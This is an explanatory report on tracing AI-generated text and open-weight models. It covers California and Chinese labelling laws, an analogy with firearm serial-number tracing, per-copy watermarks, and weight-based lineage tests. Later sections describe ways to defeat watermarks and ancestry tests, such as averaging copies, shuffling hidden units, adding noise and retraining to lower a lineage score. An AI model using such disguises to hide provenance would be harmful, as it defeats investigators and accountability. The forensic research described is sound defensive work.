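California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became law in September 2024. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors and are publicly accessible in the state. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer the public a free detector. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable.

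That is much better for attribution than the EU's mark, which only has to show that an AI was involved. But California's duty does not cover text, so the twenty comments about a think tank would need no disclosure even if the operator used the largest commercial chatbot in the state.

SB 942 is also meant to preserve the disclosure when a provider licenses its system to someone else. The contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

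This works for a business customer with a signed contract and a known address, but it fits an open-weight release badly. Many developers publish weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms, so a developer covered by the law would need a different licence. The 96 hours also start only when the developer discovers the change, which it rarely will. Even after a valid revocation, the downloaded weights would still work.

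A second law, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, shifts some of the responsibility to sites that host models. It moved the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and set new duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the disclosures. The rule doesn't rely on the EU's distinction between a model and a system, because the law's definition of a hosting site refers directly to weights.

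Sites such as Hugging Face are easier for a regulator to reach than thousands of anonymous developers, but it is unclear what the sites would have to check. The software used to run a model usually adds the disclosure, not the weights. If the check includes that software, a site could accept a model even though users can avoid the disclosure by running it in another program. A check of the weights alone could exclude most existing image models. Either way, a site offering a model that writes only text appears to have nothing to check, because the disclosures are for images, video and audio.

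Federal policy could also affect these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge.

### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and to add hidden labels to the metadata of files. A hidden label identifies the service provider by name or code and includes a reference number for the content. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them, so plain text copied out of a file no longer has the hidden label.

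The measures involve social media platforms more closely than the EU's rules do. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. Users must also declare AI-generated content when they post it.

Under China's rules, a service may give a user content without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records, including information about the recipient, for at least six months, which creates the kind of evidence investigators want. The EU's Code, by contrast, leaves logging optional.

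The measures give open-weight models no special status. The duties fall on online services, and the 2023 rules on generative AI, on which the measures build, do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights as a public chatbot in China has to label the output, but publishing the weights or using them privately does not appear to trigger the duty. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label, but a self-hosted model may not produce one. An operator who used a private system to write for foreign readers on foreign platforms would also avoid the checks that Chinese platforms carry out.

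### What marking by lawful users can achieve

Defenders of these laws can concede that covert operators will ignore them. Most people who use AI are not covert operators, and most don't run their own models. If the law makes marking the default in the applications people use, a large amount of text will be marked that otherwise wouldn't be. The law also makes it harder for a company to attract customers by leaving the mark out of its application.

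Marking lawful AI output might help an investigation by narrowing the search. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day. People write 90,000 of them, lawful AI services write 9,900, and a covert operator's self-hosted model writes 100. Because of the law, 90% of the lawful AI posts carry detectable marks, but none of the operator's do. Once the platform sets aside the marked posts, the remaining AI posts are 990 from lawful services and 100 from the operator. The operator's share of the AI posts under suspicion rises from 1% to about 9%.

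But the 90,000 human posts are also unmarked, so the operator's share of unmarked posts is about 0.1%, almost the same as before. The law narrows the search only if the platform can tell AI writing from human writing by other means, such as style, which is harder with short comments.

The benefit also depends on marking rules applying to lawful users, and the EU's rules don't cover many of them. A hobbyist running a bare model can legally produce unmarked text, and so can a company that publishes code or translations. Unmarked text is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and treating it as a warning sign would put ordinary users of open-weight models under suspicion along with the operator.

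Legal duties can still matter once investigators have identified an operator. If they found on a seized server that a consultancy had posted thousands of unlabelled articles, a regulator could fine the consultancy without proving that the articles were false. The prospect of a fine might deter a public relations firm with offices in Paris, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

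A stricter law could close the gap between models and systems by requiring developers to mark weights before publishing them and barring download sites from offering unmarked ones. The marks would still have the technical weaknesses of any watermark embedded in weights, and developers in countries without such a law could keep publishing unmarked models.

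## What firearm serial numbers show about removable marks

The United States has required makers and importers to put a serial number on every firearm since the Gun Control Act of 1968, but anyone with a metal file can remove it. This experience gives some idea of what a legal requirement to mark model weights could achieve, although guns differ from downloadable weights in ways that limit the comparison.

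### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

A trace starts when police recover a gun and want to know how its possessor got it. They send its markings to a centre run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates guns. ATF's *National Tracing Center* describes the procedure:

1. The centre uses the markings to identify the maker or importer.
2. It follows that serial number through the wholesalers and dealers that handled the gun.
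3. The last dealer's sales records give the name of the most recent known retail buyer.

A dealer that closes must send its records to the centre within 30 days. Federal law forbids a national register of gun owners, so staff can search these records by serial number but not by name.

The centre received 654,879 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. Of the guns recovered in the US in 2023 and submitted for tracing, 79.8% were traced to a buyer, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, which has the most recent detailed results.

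Sometimes the buyer of a traced gun is the culprit. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, a trace of the gun he left behind identified him as its buyer, and police arrested him within hours. ATF (2026) presents the case as proof that tracing works. But among guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, the buyer was also the person found with the gun in only 12.8% of cases. They were different people in 55.8%, and police had no known possessor in the rest. Private resales and thefts usually leave no dealer's record, so a successful trace tends to give detectives somebody to question.

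Damaged serial numbers cause fewer failures than might be expected. Between 2017 and 2021, ATF could not identify a buyer for about 440,000 of 1.9 million guns. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) gives the reasons:

| Why the trace found no buyer | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Police supplied incomplete or invalid details | 7.2% |
| The dealer's record was missing | 5.0% |
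| The gun was too old or predated the 1968 Act | 3.4% |
| The serial number was partial or obliterated | 2.5% |
| The gun had gone to a government agency, the police or the military | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 3.4% |

Missing records caused twice as many traces to fail as damaged serial numbers did. Records from closed dealers alone made it possible to complete 46% of the trace requests made in 2022 and 2023.

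In May, ATF (2026) proposed keeping those records for 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely. Once nobody holds a gun's record, the gun can't be traced, even if its serial number is legible. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun control group Everytown, objects that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. ATF argues that such traces are a shrinking share of the total and that older guns are more likely to have changed hands privately.

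### Guns with the number removed

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a gun with a removed, obliterated or altered serial number if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove who removed the number. In *United States v. Price* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the ban, reasoning that people do not commonly use such guns for lawful purposes.

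A serial number can sometimes be recovered after it has been filed off. Stamping a digit into steel compresses the metal underneath, and some of that compressed metal may remain after the owner files the surface smooth. A laboratory examiner polishes the area and applies an acid solution, which attacks the compressed metal at a different rate than the surrounding metal, and the digits may reappear long enough to photograph. If the owner ground or drilled below the compressed layer, the digits cannot be restored.

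It is hard to say how often restoration works. ATF has an Obliterated Serial Number Program, but its description of the tracing centre gives no success rate. We can't work out the rate from the 2.5% in the table, because that figure counts only failures. A gun with a restored number could be among the successful traces, and police may never submit a gun they consider hopeless.

### Guns that never had a number

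Criminals don't need to remove a serial number if they can get a gun without one. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* reports that police recovered and submitted for tracing 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. The 2023 figure includes 5,816 devices that convert guns to automatic fire, and part of the increase is due to police getting better at recognizing home-made guns. Even without the conversion devices, the 2023 total is more than twice the roughly 9,700 traces a year that failed between 2017 and 2021 because of a damaged number. Most of these home-made guns have no traceable markings, but some have copied or invented markings, which can lead police to the wrong person, much as a forged watermark could.

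Many guns without serial numbers were built from kits. Some sellers maintained that a box of parts was not a "firearm", so they sold kits without serial numbers, sales records or background checks. In 2022 ATF adopted a rule covering kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily turn into a working weapon. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), rejecting the claim that the Gun Control Act of 1968 could never cover such products. The majority pointed to a Polymer80 kit that contained every part of a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble. It did not decide whether less complete kits also count as firearms.

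Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a Texas judge found the rule unconstitutional on grounds that the Supreme Court had not considered. His order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, and only for some of the company's products. Stempel's *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (2026) reports that days later a federal appeals court threw out a separate challenge by California and the gun control group Giffords.

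The kit sellers' argument closely resembles the EU's distinction between a model and a system. In both cases, the supplier provides a nearly finished version of the product that the law regulates, and the customer completes it. *VanDerStok* suggests that a legislature or regulator can close part of this gap in coverage by including products that need only minutes of further work, which would describe most published weights.

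Such a rule works on companies that sell kits, but it cannot do much about a person with a 3D printer. In one Wisconsin basement, investigators found printers, memory cards containing gun designs, and a working plastic pistol that a metal detector missed. Model weights are more like the designs than the pistol, because anyone who has a design file can copy it and use it to make an unnumbered gun.

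### An international agreement built on marks

In December 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the International Tracing Instrument, which covers small arms and light weapons. It is a political commitment that does not legally bind states. States agree to have manufacturers put a unique mark on each weapon, to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and most other records for at least 20, and to answer one another's tracing requests. The marks should be durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable after someone has tried to remove them.

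The instrument also lets a state delay, limit or refuse an answer for reasons such as national security. A government that secretly armed a militia could therefore decline to say where the weapons went without breaking its commitment.

There is little evidence on whether states comply. They are supposed to report every two years, but not all of them do, and no inspectors check the reports. A report can show that a country has a marking law without showing that its officials trace the guns they seize. According to ATF, law enforcement agencies in 52 countries, about a quarter of the UN's membership, use its electronic tracing system. This understates how many countries cooperate, because others can send requests through diplomatic or police channels. Still, the figure suggests that cross-border tracing depends heavily on a state with good records choosing to share them.

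### Maryland's database of fired cartridge cases

A serial number is on the gun, but police at a shooting often find only cartridge cases. A gun's firing pin and other parts leave small marks on each case. In 2000, Maryland passed a law requiring manufacturers to supply a fired case with every new handgun sold in the state. Police stored images of these cases so that, in principle, they could match a case from a crime scene to a gun and then to its buyer.

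Maryland collected more than 300,000 cartridge cases for its database and spent about $5 million. The police could not credit the system with solving a crime by itself, and the state abandoned it in 2015. One problem was that the database did not include guns bought earlier or in another state. Another was that guns of the same model leave very similar marks. The National Research Council advised against a national version in 2008 because this similarity meant a search would return too many candidates.

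A different kind of ballistic database, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, is still in use. It compares cartridge cases from crime scenes with each other and with test shots from recovered guns, so that police can tell when two shootings may involve the same weapon. In the 2025 fiscal year it took in 623,142 new entries and produced 193,269 leads, which are probable matches, and 3,849 hits, which are matches that an examiner has confirmed under a microscope. Examiners check only some leads, so the gap between the two figures is not an error rate.

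Attempts to identify a model from its style have the same two problems: missing reference samples and related models that write alike. The national network's more modest approach might work better here. An investigator could check whether two sets of posts came from the same unusual fine-tune without knowing who made it. But unmodified copies of an AI model are identical, whereas two guns of the same model differ slightly in their metal parts. If two campaigns both used ordinary Qwen, a stylistic match between them would not be evidence that the same people ran them.

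### Where a gun and a model differ

The main points of comparison are as follows.

| | Numbered gun | Open-weight model with a mark in its weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the mark identifies | One object | Every copy of one release |
| Where investigators find it | On the gun | In the model's text, if there is enough of it |
| Record of transfers | A dealer's record of a retail buyer | At best a record of the first download |
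| Effect of passing it on | The first owner no longer has it | Both people have it |
| Effect of ordinary use | None | Fine-tuning and merging can weaken the mark |
| Sign of removal | Usually visible damage | None without a technical test |
| Recovery after removal | Laboratories can restore some numbers | Lineage tests may identify the base model |

The model's mark has the advantage of appearing in the output, whereas a serial number is useless until police have the gun. The closest firearm equivalent is microstamping, in which the firing pin stamps a code onto each cartridge case. California passed a law in 2007 to require it in new models of semiautomatic pistol, but for years afterwards no manufacturer sold a compliant model there. AI developers could likewise withhold new releases from places that require them to mark weights.

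The larger difference is that models can be copied. Only one person has a particular gun at any moment, so if its buyer sells it, detectives can ask who has it now. A model's mark leads only to a release, which many people may be using at once.

### A separate mark for each downloader

A developer could try to make the mark work more like a serial number by giving every downloader a slightly different copy. The developer would check each person's identity, add a different set of small random changes to the weights, and record who received which set. It would then be able to trace a text to the person who downloaded the copy that produced it.

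The first difficulty is that testing a text against many people's marks produces false matches. Suppose a million people have downloaded the model, and the developer tests a suspect text against each person's mark. At a false-positive rate of 1% per test, about 10,000 innocent people would match. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, each test would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million. For a score that follows a normal distribution, as GaussMark's does, that raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 5.6 standard deviations. The score from a marked text grows roughly with the square root of its length, so reaching the higher threshold takes nearly six times as much text.

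Merging copies does more damage. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $w_i$ the changes that identify person $i$. Someone who obtains $n$ copies can average them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta + w_i) = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The averaged model still works because the copies share the weights $\theta$, but each person's mark has $1/n$ of its original strength. If the score is proportional to that strength, an investigator needs about $n^2$ times as much text to find the mark, or 100 times as much with ten copies. One operator could collect those ten copies under false names. Subtracting one copy from another also cancels $\theta$ and shows where their marks differ.

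Cryptographers have designed codes that can identify at least one member of a group that combines its copies. These codes must lengthen with roughly the square of the group's size, which requires more room for the mark and more text to read it. Many also assume that the group cannot alter parts of the mark it cannot find. That may be reasonable for a film, but fine-tuning a model changes its weights wherever the mark is.

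An operator may not need any of these techniques, because most open-weight licences let people share the models they download. If one person posts a copy publicly, everyone who uses it will produce text with that person's mark. Many people already get models this way, from volunteers who post quantized versions of popular releases, and a detector would repeatedly identify the volunteer instead of the user. Banning resharing would stop the honest volunteers, but it would also remove much of what makes an open release useful, and a single leaked copy could still supply everyone else.

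Marking each copy separately makes more sense for a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. If Meta had put a different mark in the copy sent to each of a few thousand known recipients, it might have been able to tell whose copy had leaked. The mark would have done little to identify people who later used the model.

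### Penalties for removal and records of transfer

Lawmakers could plausibly adapt the offence of possessing a gun with no legible serial number to AI models. They could make it illegal to deliberately remove a mark from a model's weights, or to use or distribute a model knowing that someone had removed its mark. As with the EU's labelling duty, nobody would have to prove that the operator's posts were false.

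A counterpart for model watermarks would have to be narrower than the gun law. The appeals court in *Price* could assume that law-abiding owners have little reason to grind off a serial number, but fine-tuning and merging have many legitimate uses and can erase a watermark by accident. A person who downloads a fine-tuned model also has no practical way to tell that it once had a watermark, whereas a gun owner can see a scraped patch of metal. The offence would therefore have to require proof of knowledge or intent, which messages between operators might provide but the weights alone could not.

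The record-keeping lesson carries over to AI better. US gun tracing depends more on licensed businesses recording each sale than on serial numbers being impossible to remove. Companies that host AI models, sites that offer downloads and firms that rent out computers could keep comparable records because they still deal directly with users. Requiring them to do so could produce leads even when a model has no mark. Download records lose much of their value once copies circulate elsewhere, but rental records can still help because an operator who rents a machine has to pay for it.

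## The view that a seized model's ancestry can be proved

The text a self-hosted model produces may be untraceable, but police who seize the disk holding the model can examine its weights directly. On this view, the weights can prove which public model a private copy came from, even if the operator has fine-tuned it, renamed it and trained away its watermark.

The easiest case to prove is an unmodified copy of a public release. Software can reduce any file to a short code called a hash, and if the seized file has the same hash as the release, the two are identical. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a modified model calls for a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model's weights descend from another's. For this test, the investigator needs the weights of the suspected base model. If that model is closed, the company that owns it would have to supply them.

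### Why a modified model stays close to its base

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training changes in many small steps. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with very different weights, even if they use the same design and data. This can happen because many different sets of weights do the same job. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which combines the layer's inputs using its own weights. The layer adds up their results, so the order of the units doesn't affect the output.

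In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) point out that training does not push a model to rearrange its units, because the gradient it follows is zero in any direction that leaves the output unchanged. The arrangement set by the model's random starting weights therefore persists through the original training and any later fine-tuning. This argument is exact for some training algorithms but not for the widely used AdamW. The paper's lineage test still worked on models that developers had trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

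Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, measured how close a modified model's weights stay to the original's. They treated all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 100% if the lists point in the same direction and near zero if they are unrelated. Ten models built on Meta's LLaMA-7B all scored above 99.5% against it, including one trained further on 20 gigabytes of text to improve its Chinese. Four models of the same design trained from scratch, including Meta's LLaMA-2, scored between 0.95% and 1.51%.

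Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA while pushing its weights away from their original direction. When the similarity had fallen to 97%, the model's average score on standard benchmarks was 40.3, compared with 62.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. At 87%, its scores were close to chance.

### A test based on shuffled units

Cosine similarity does not show how often unrelated models would look alike by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this with a permutation test. They assume that the two models were trained from separate random starting weights, then calculate how likely a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one would be.

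Suppose a layer had only four hidden units, each with two weights:

| Hidden unit | Public base | Seized model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4, 0.8 | −0.5, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.7 | 0.3, −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.6, −0.5 | −0.6, −0.4 |

The gap between the two layers, measured as the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights, is 0.07. The base's four units can be arranged in 24 orders, and the closest of the other 23 gives a gap of 1.67. If the models were unrelated, each of the 24 orders would be equally likely to fit the seized model best, so the original order would be the best fit only one time in 24, or about 4% of the time.

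A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units, which allows far too many orders to try. The test instead draws $T$ random shuffles and counts the number $k$ that fit at least as well as the original order:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01. To get a stronger result without more shuffling, Zhu and colleagues also pair the units of the two models one-to-one, matching them to be as similar as possible. If the models are related, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position in the other model, whereas unrelated models produce a random pairing. A standard formula gives the chance that a random pairing would line up this well. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

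Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair and unremarkable for the others. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, a link that Mistral's chief executive had acknowledged.

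Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its word predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were. This supports the view's main claim that weights can be good evidence when outputs are not.

The permutation test's false-positive rate doesn't depend on either model's training data or on any assumption about how the seized model was made. This holds only if the base model's training treated all hidden units alike, as common methods do. Zhu and colleagues checked the test on two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts, and it correctly found no relationship.

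But an operator could defeat the test by shuffling the finished model's units, which would not affect its output. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle must move both together or the model breaks. The second version pairs the units of the two models once using each set of weights, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version also works on models with different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

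This version has no proven false-positive rate. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as genuine p-values would be, but this evidence from known models doesn't guarantee the same for a new one.

### Quantities that a disguise leaves unchanged

Another way to deal with rearranged weights is to compare only quantities that rearranging cannot change. If a calculation multiplies by 6 and then by 2, someone could disguise it by multiplying by 3 and then by 4, which changes both numbers but leaves their product at 12.

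Zeng and colleagues apply this to attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. It uses two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, whose product affects the output. An operator can multiply the first by any invertible matrix $C$ and cancel the effect in the second:

$$(W_Q C)(W_K C^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q C C^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

The product is the same even though both matrices look new. HuRef combines three such products with the model's representations of rare words, so reordering those representations doesn't change the result either. The ten LLaMA descendants scored between 91% and 99.95% on these quantities, and the four independent models scored between 0.03% and 3.2%. HuRef can also turn the result into a picture of a dog, with similar dogs for models that share a base.

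*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) extends the idea and reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs after six kinds of modification, with a computation time of under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on 48 modified models. HuRef and two other methods that use the model's internals identified the correct base every time. Two methods that depend on secret questions and answers planted before release succeeded in only 52% and 58% of cases.

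### Descendants, strangers and imitators

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a simpler test. A typical layer takes the running result of the calculation and adds a correction to it. One matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, feeds the hidden units, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, turns their results into the correction. The test multiplies the two and removes one component:

$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}, \qquad R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

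Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $d$ is its size, and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$. Shuffling the hidden units leaves $M$ unchanged. Without the subtraction, unrelated models would look slightly alike, because training pushes $M$ towards a multiple of the identity in every model of this type. The final score is the cosine similarity between the two models' $R$ matrices, averaged over the layers.

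Thakur and Khoury first tested the method on small language models with about 30 million parameters, which they had trained on children's stories:

| Relation to the reference model | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 6 | 0.999 |
| Copy with a LoRA addition merged in | 3 | 0.998 |
| Copy with further training | 3 | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30–70% of its weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
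| Distilled model | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independent model | 21 | 0.003 |

Every descendant scored at least 0.855, and every other model scored at most 0.004. The two groups' scores also did not overlap on a second benchmark of small networks that do not process language.

The distilled models matter most for attribution. They had learned from the reference model's output and agreed with it more often than before, but they had started from fresh random weights and scored like unrelated models. A style classifier would tend to mistake such a model for its teacher. When a developer distils one company's model into another company's open weights, the two kinds of test can give different answers and both be right. For example, the Qwen model that Ko and colleagues' classifier assigned to GPT should still have weights that match Qwen's.

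On full-sized public models, two close relatives of Llama 2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven independent models of about the same size scored at most 0.0004. The gap is large, but the formal guarantee is weak because a suspect that scores higher than all $n$ unrelated models gets a p-value of $1/(n+1)$, which is 1 in 8 for seven models. The test also requires the two models to have the same number of layers and the same internal width.

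### Tests that only put questions to the model

Zhang and colleagues designed Stemma for cases where investigators can send requests to a suspect model but cannot copy its weights, for example because it is still running on somebody else's server. It tests the suspect model with multiple-choice questions that the base model answers wrongly in a consistent and unusual way. Two models that share a set of odd mistakes are likely to be related, whereas shared correct answers would be poor evidence because any good model might give them.

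Stemma chooses questions on which the base model gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, favors that answer by a clear margin, and seldom agrees with unrelated models. In one demonstration with Qwen2.5-7B, a descendant matched the base on 39 of 40 chosen questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 randomly drawn questions, the descendant matched the base on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

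Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate in a test on 770 pairs from 56 public models. When Zhang and colleagues varied the prompts, sampling settings and other running conditions, the detection rate on another set of pairs was 93.5%. These tests assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to detect or evade the questions.

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for strings of text that make the base model slightly more likely to choose one random word over another, then check whether the suspect model has the same tendencies. They tested the method on almost 700 modified versions of five base models and kept false positives close to zero. Most of the few descendants it missed had become much worse at ordinary tasks.

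Models can also behave alike because they were trained on the same data. Wu and colleagues compared which next words different models considered likely. The average overlap was 0.48 between models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their actual bases, and 0.22 between models with no known connection. An investigator who has the weights and can also query the model should therefore rely mainly on the weights.

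Still, the answers to a well-chosen question can be persuasive evidence. In 2024, people suspected that Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included the models' readings of rare oracle-bone inscriptions, which an independent developer was unlikely to have taught a model to read.

### Models that state no parent

Lineage tests are useful partly because developers don't always state which model they started from. On Hugging Face, the field for this is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues, which found that over 60% of models on the site have no parent listed. Some of these models have no parent, and many people leave the field blank, so a missing entry does not by itself show that a developer is hiding something. But an investigator cannot rely on the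 site's records to trace a seized model's ancestry.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, also called modelDNA, to fill the gap. It samples the same positions in each model, downloading about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, and compares the samples with those from 37 well-known base models. This takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a test with 13 models whose developers had documented their origins, the tool ranked the correct parent first each time and made no false match in 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

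The tool can sometimes also recover which models were merged to make another, and in what proportions. Monarch-7B's creator had said that the model combined three others in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%. From the samples alone, modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, someone has to supply the right candidates, and if the list is incomplete, the estimates describe more distant ancestors.

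Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool does not name a parent when the evidence is unclear. Even for a strong match, it reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir call the group anonymous, but *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) credits the analysis to Do-hyeon Yoon and five others in its reference list. Huawei denied the accusation. The group's online repository later disappeared, and no neutral body settled the matter.

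The analysis calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each attention layer, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last produces a curve for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, while those for unrelated models typically had correlations between about 0.3 and 0.7.

In a comparison by Zhang and Goldstein, the method caught 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. But the curve reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, and models might have similar curves because their developers used similar training recipes. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured almost the same quantity, the overall size of the weights in each layer. They found that models of different sizes from one series had more similar curves than models from unrelated developers.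 This gives the concern some support, because models of different sizes in a series usually share a recipe but no weights. But models with a common base had even more similar curves, so a correlation of 0.927 is still a reason for suspicion.

A test that matches individual hidden units, or compares products of weight matrices as HuRef does, would be better evidence because training two models with the same recipe does not put their hidden units in the same order. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could run such tests. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models but listed it only as of "unclear origin".

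The dispute gives reason to doubt that lineage tests will settle accusations between governments. Both models were public, and the accused developer was known from the start. Yet people did not agree on what one striking number meant, partly because they argued about it for days before seeing how it compared with the figures for unrelated models.

### Deliberate disguise

Most developers of modified models have no reason to hide the models' origins, so an ancestry test's high scores on public models are weak evidence that it would work against an operator determined to hide them. Researchers have tested several kinds of disguise, with mixed results.

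Rearranging a model's internal units defeats simple comparisons. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public models, ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while their own score barely changed. Zhu and colleagues found other rearrangements that evade HuRef but not their second test. They also replaced layers of a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with wider layers they had trained from scratch to do the same job, and the test still detected every one.

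Adding random noise damages a model before it hides the model's ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the original values to the part of a Llama model that represents words. Its score on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 54% to 26%, about chance, but their test still matched it to the original. They also gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it to use it. The test found no significant link to the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion, once the new word representations had taken on the model's old arrangement.

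Someone can also change a model's structure. *FNF* (2026) notes that many tests assume two models have the same structure, so they cannot handle copied weights in a model with extra layers. SOLAR-10.7B is a public example. Its developers extended Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Zhang and Goldstein's test matched SOLAR's layers to the Mistral layers they came from, while modelDNA reported no match because the number of layers differed.

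Thakur and Khoury trained a descendant to lower its own lineage score, using a small network that does not process language. Bringing the score down to the detection threshold reduced the network's performance by only 1.5%, the smallest loss for a successful disguise in these studies. That is worrying, although keeping the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Nobody knows whether the losses would be similar for a large language model. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated tests researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim that modelDNA can withstand an operator who can afford extensive retraining.

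Using several kinds of test makes disguise harder. If a direct comparison of the weights shows no resemblance, but a comparison of quantities that rearranging the weights would not change shows a strong one, somebody has probably rearranged them on purpose, which may be evidence of an intent to hide. Finding no match proves much less, because the operator may have disguised the model well, trained it from scratch, or started from a base that the investigator does not have.

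### From ancestry to the text in question

Suppose police investigating a propaganda campaign seize a server and prove that the model on it descends from Qwen2.5-7B. They would then know where the weights came from but not who modified them, since the server's owner may have downloaded a version someone else had already fine-tuned. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury are also symmetric, so they can show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third.

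If police seize two machines holding models built on the same public base, subtracting that base from each model leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir note that changes from separate training runs are nearly unrelated, so a close match would suggest that the machines held the same private version or versions with a common history. This could connect two parts of an operation, but it would not identify who trained the model.

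Police also have to connect the seized model to the campaign's posts. They can do this with a log-likelihood ratio like the one in OpenStamp's detector, added up instead of averaged, which compares the seized weights with the public base:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{seized}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

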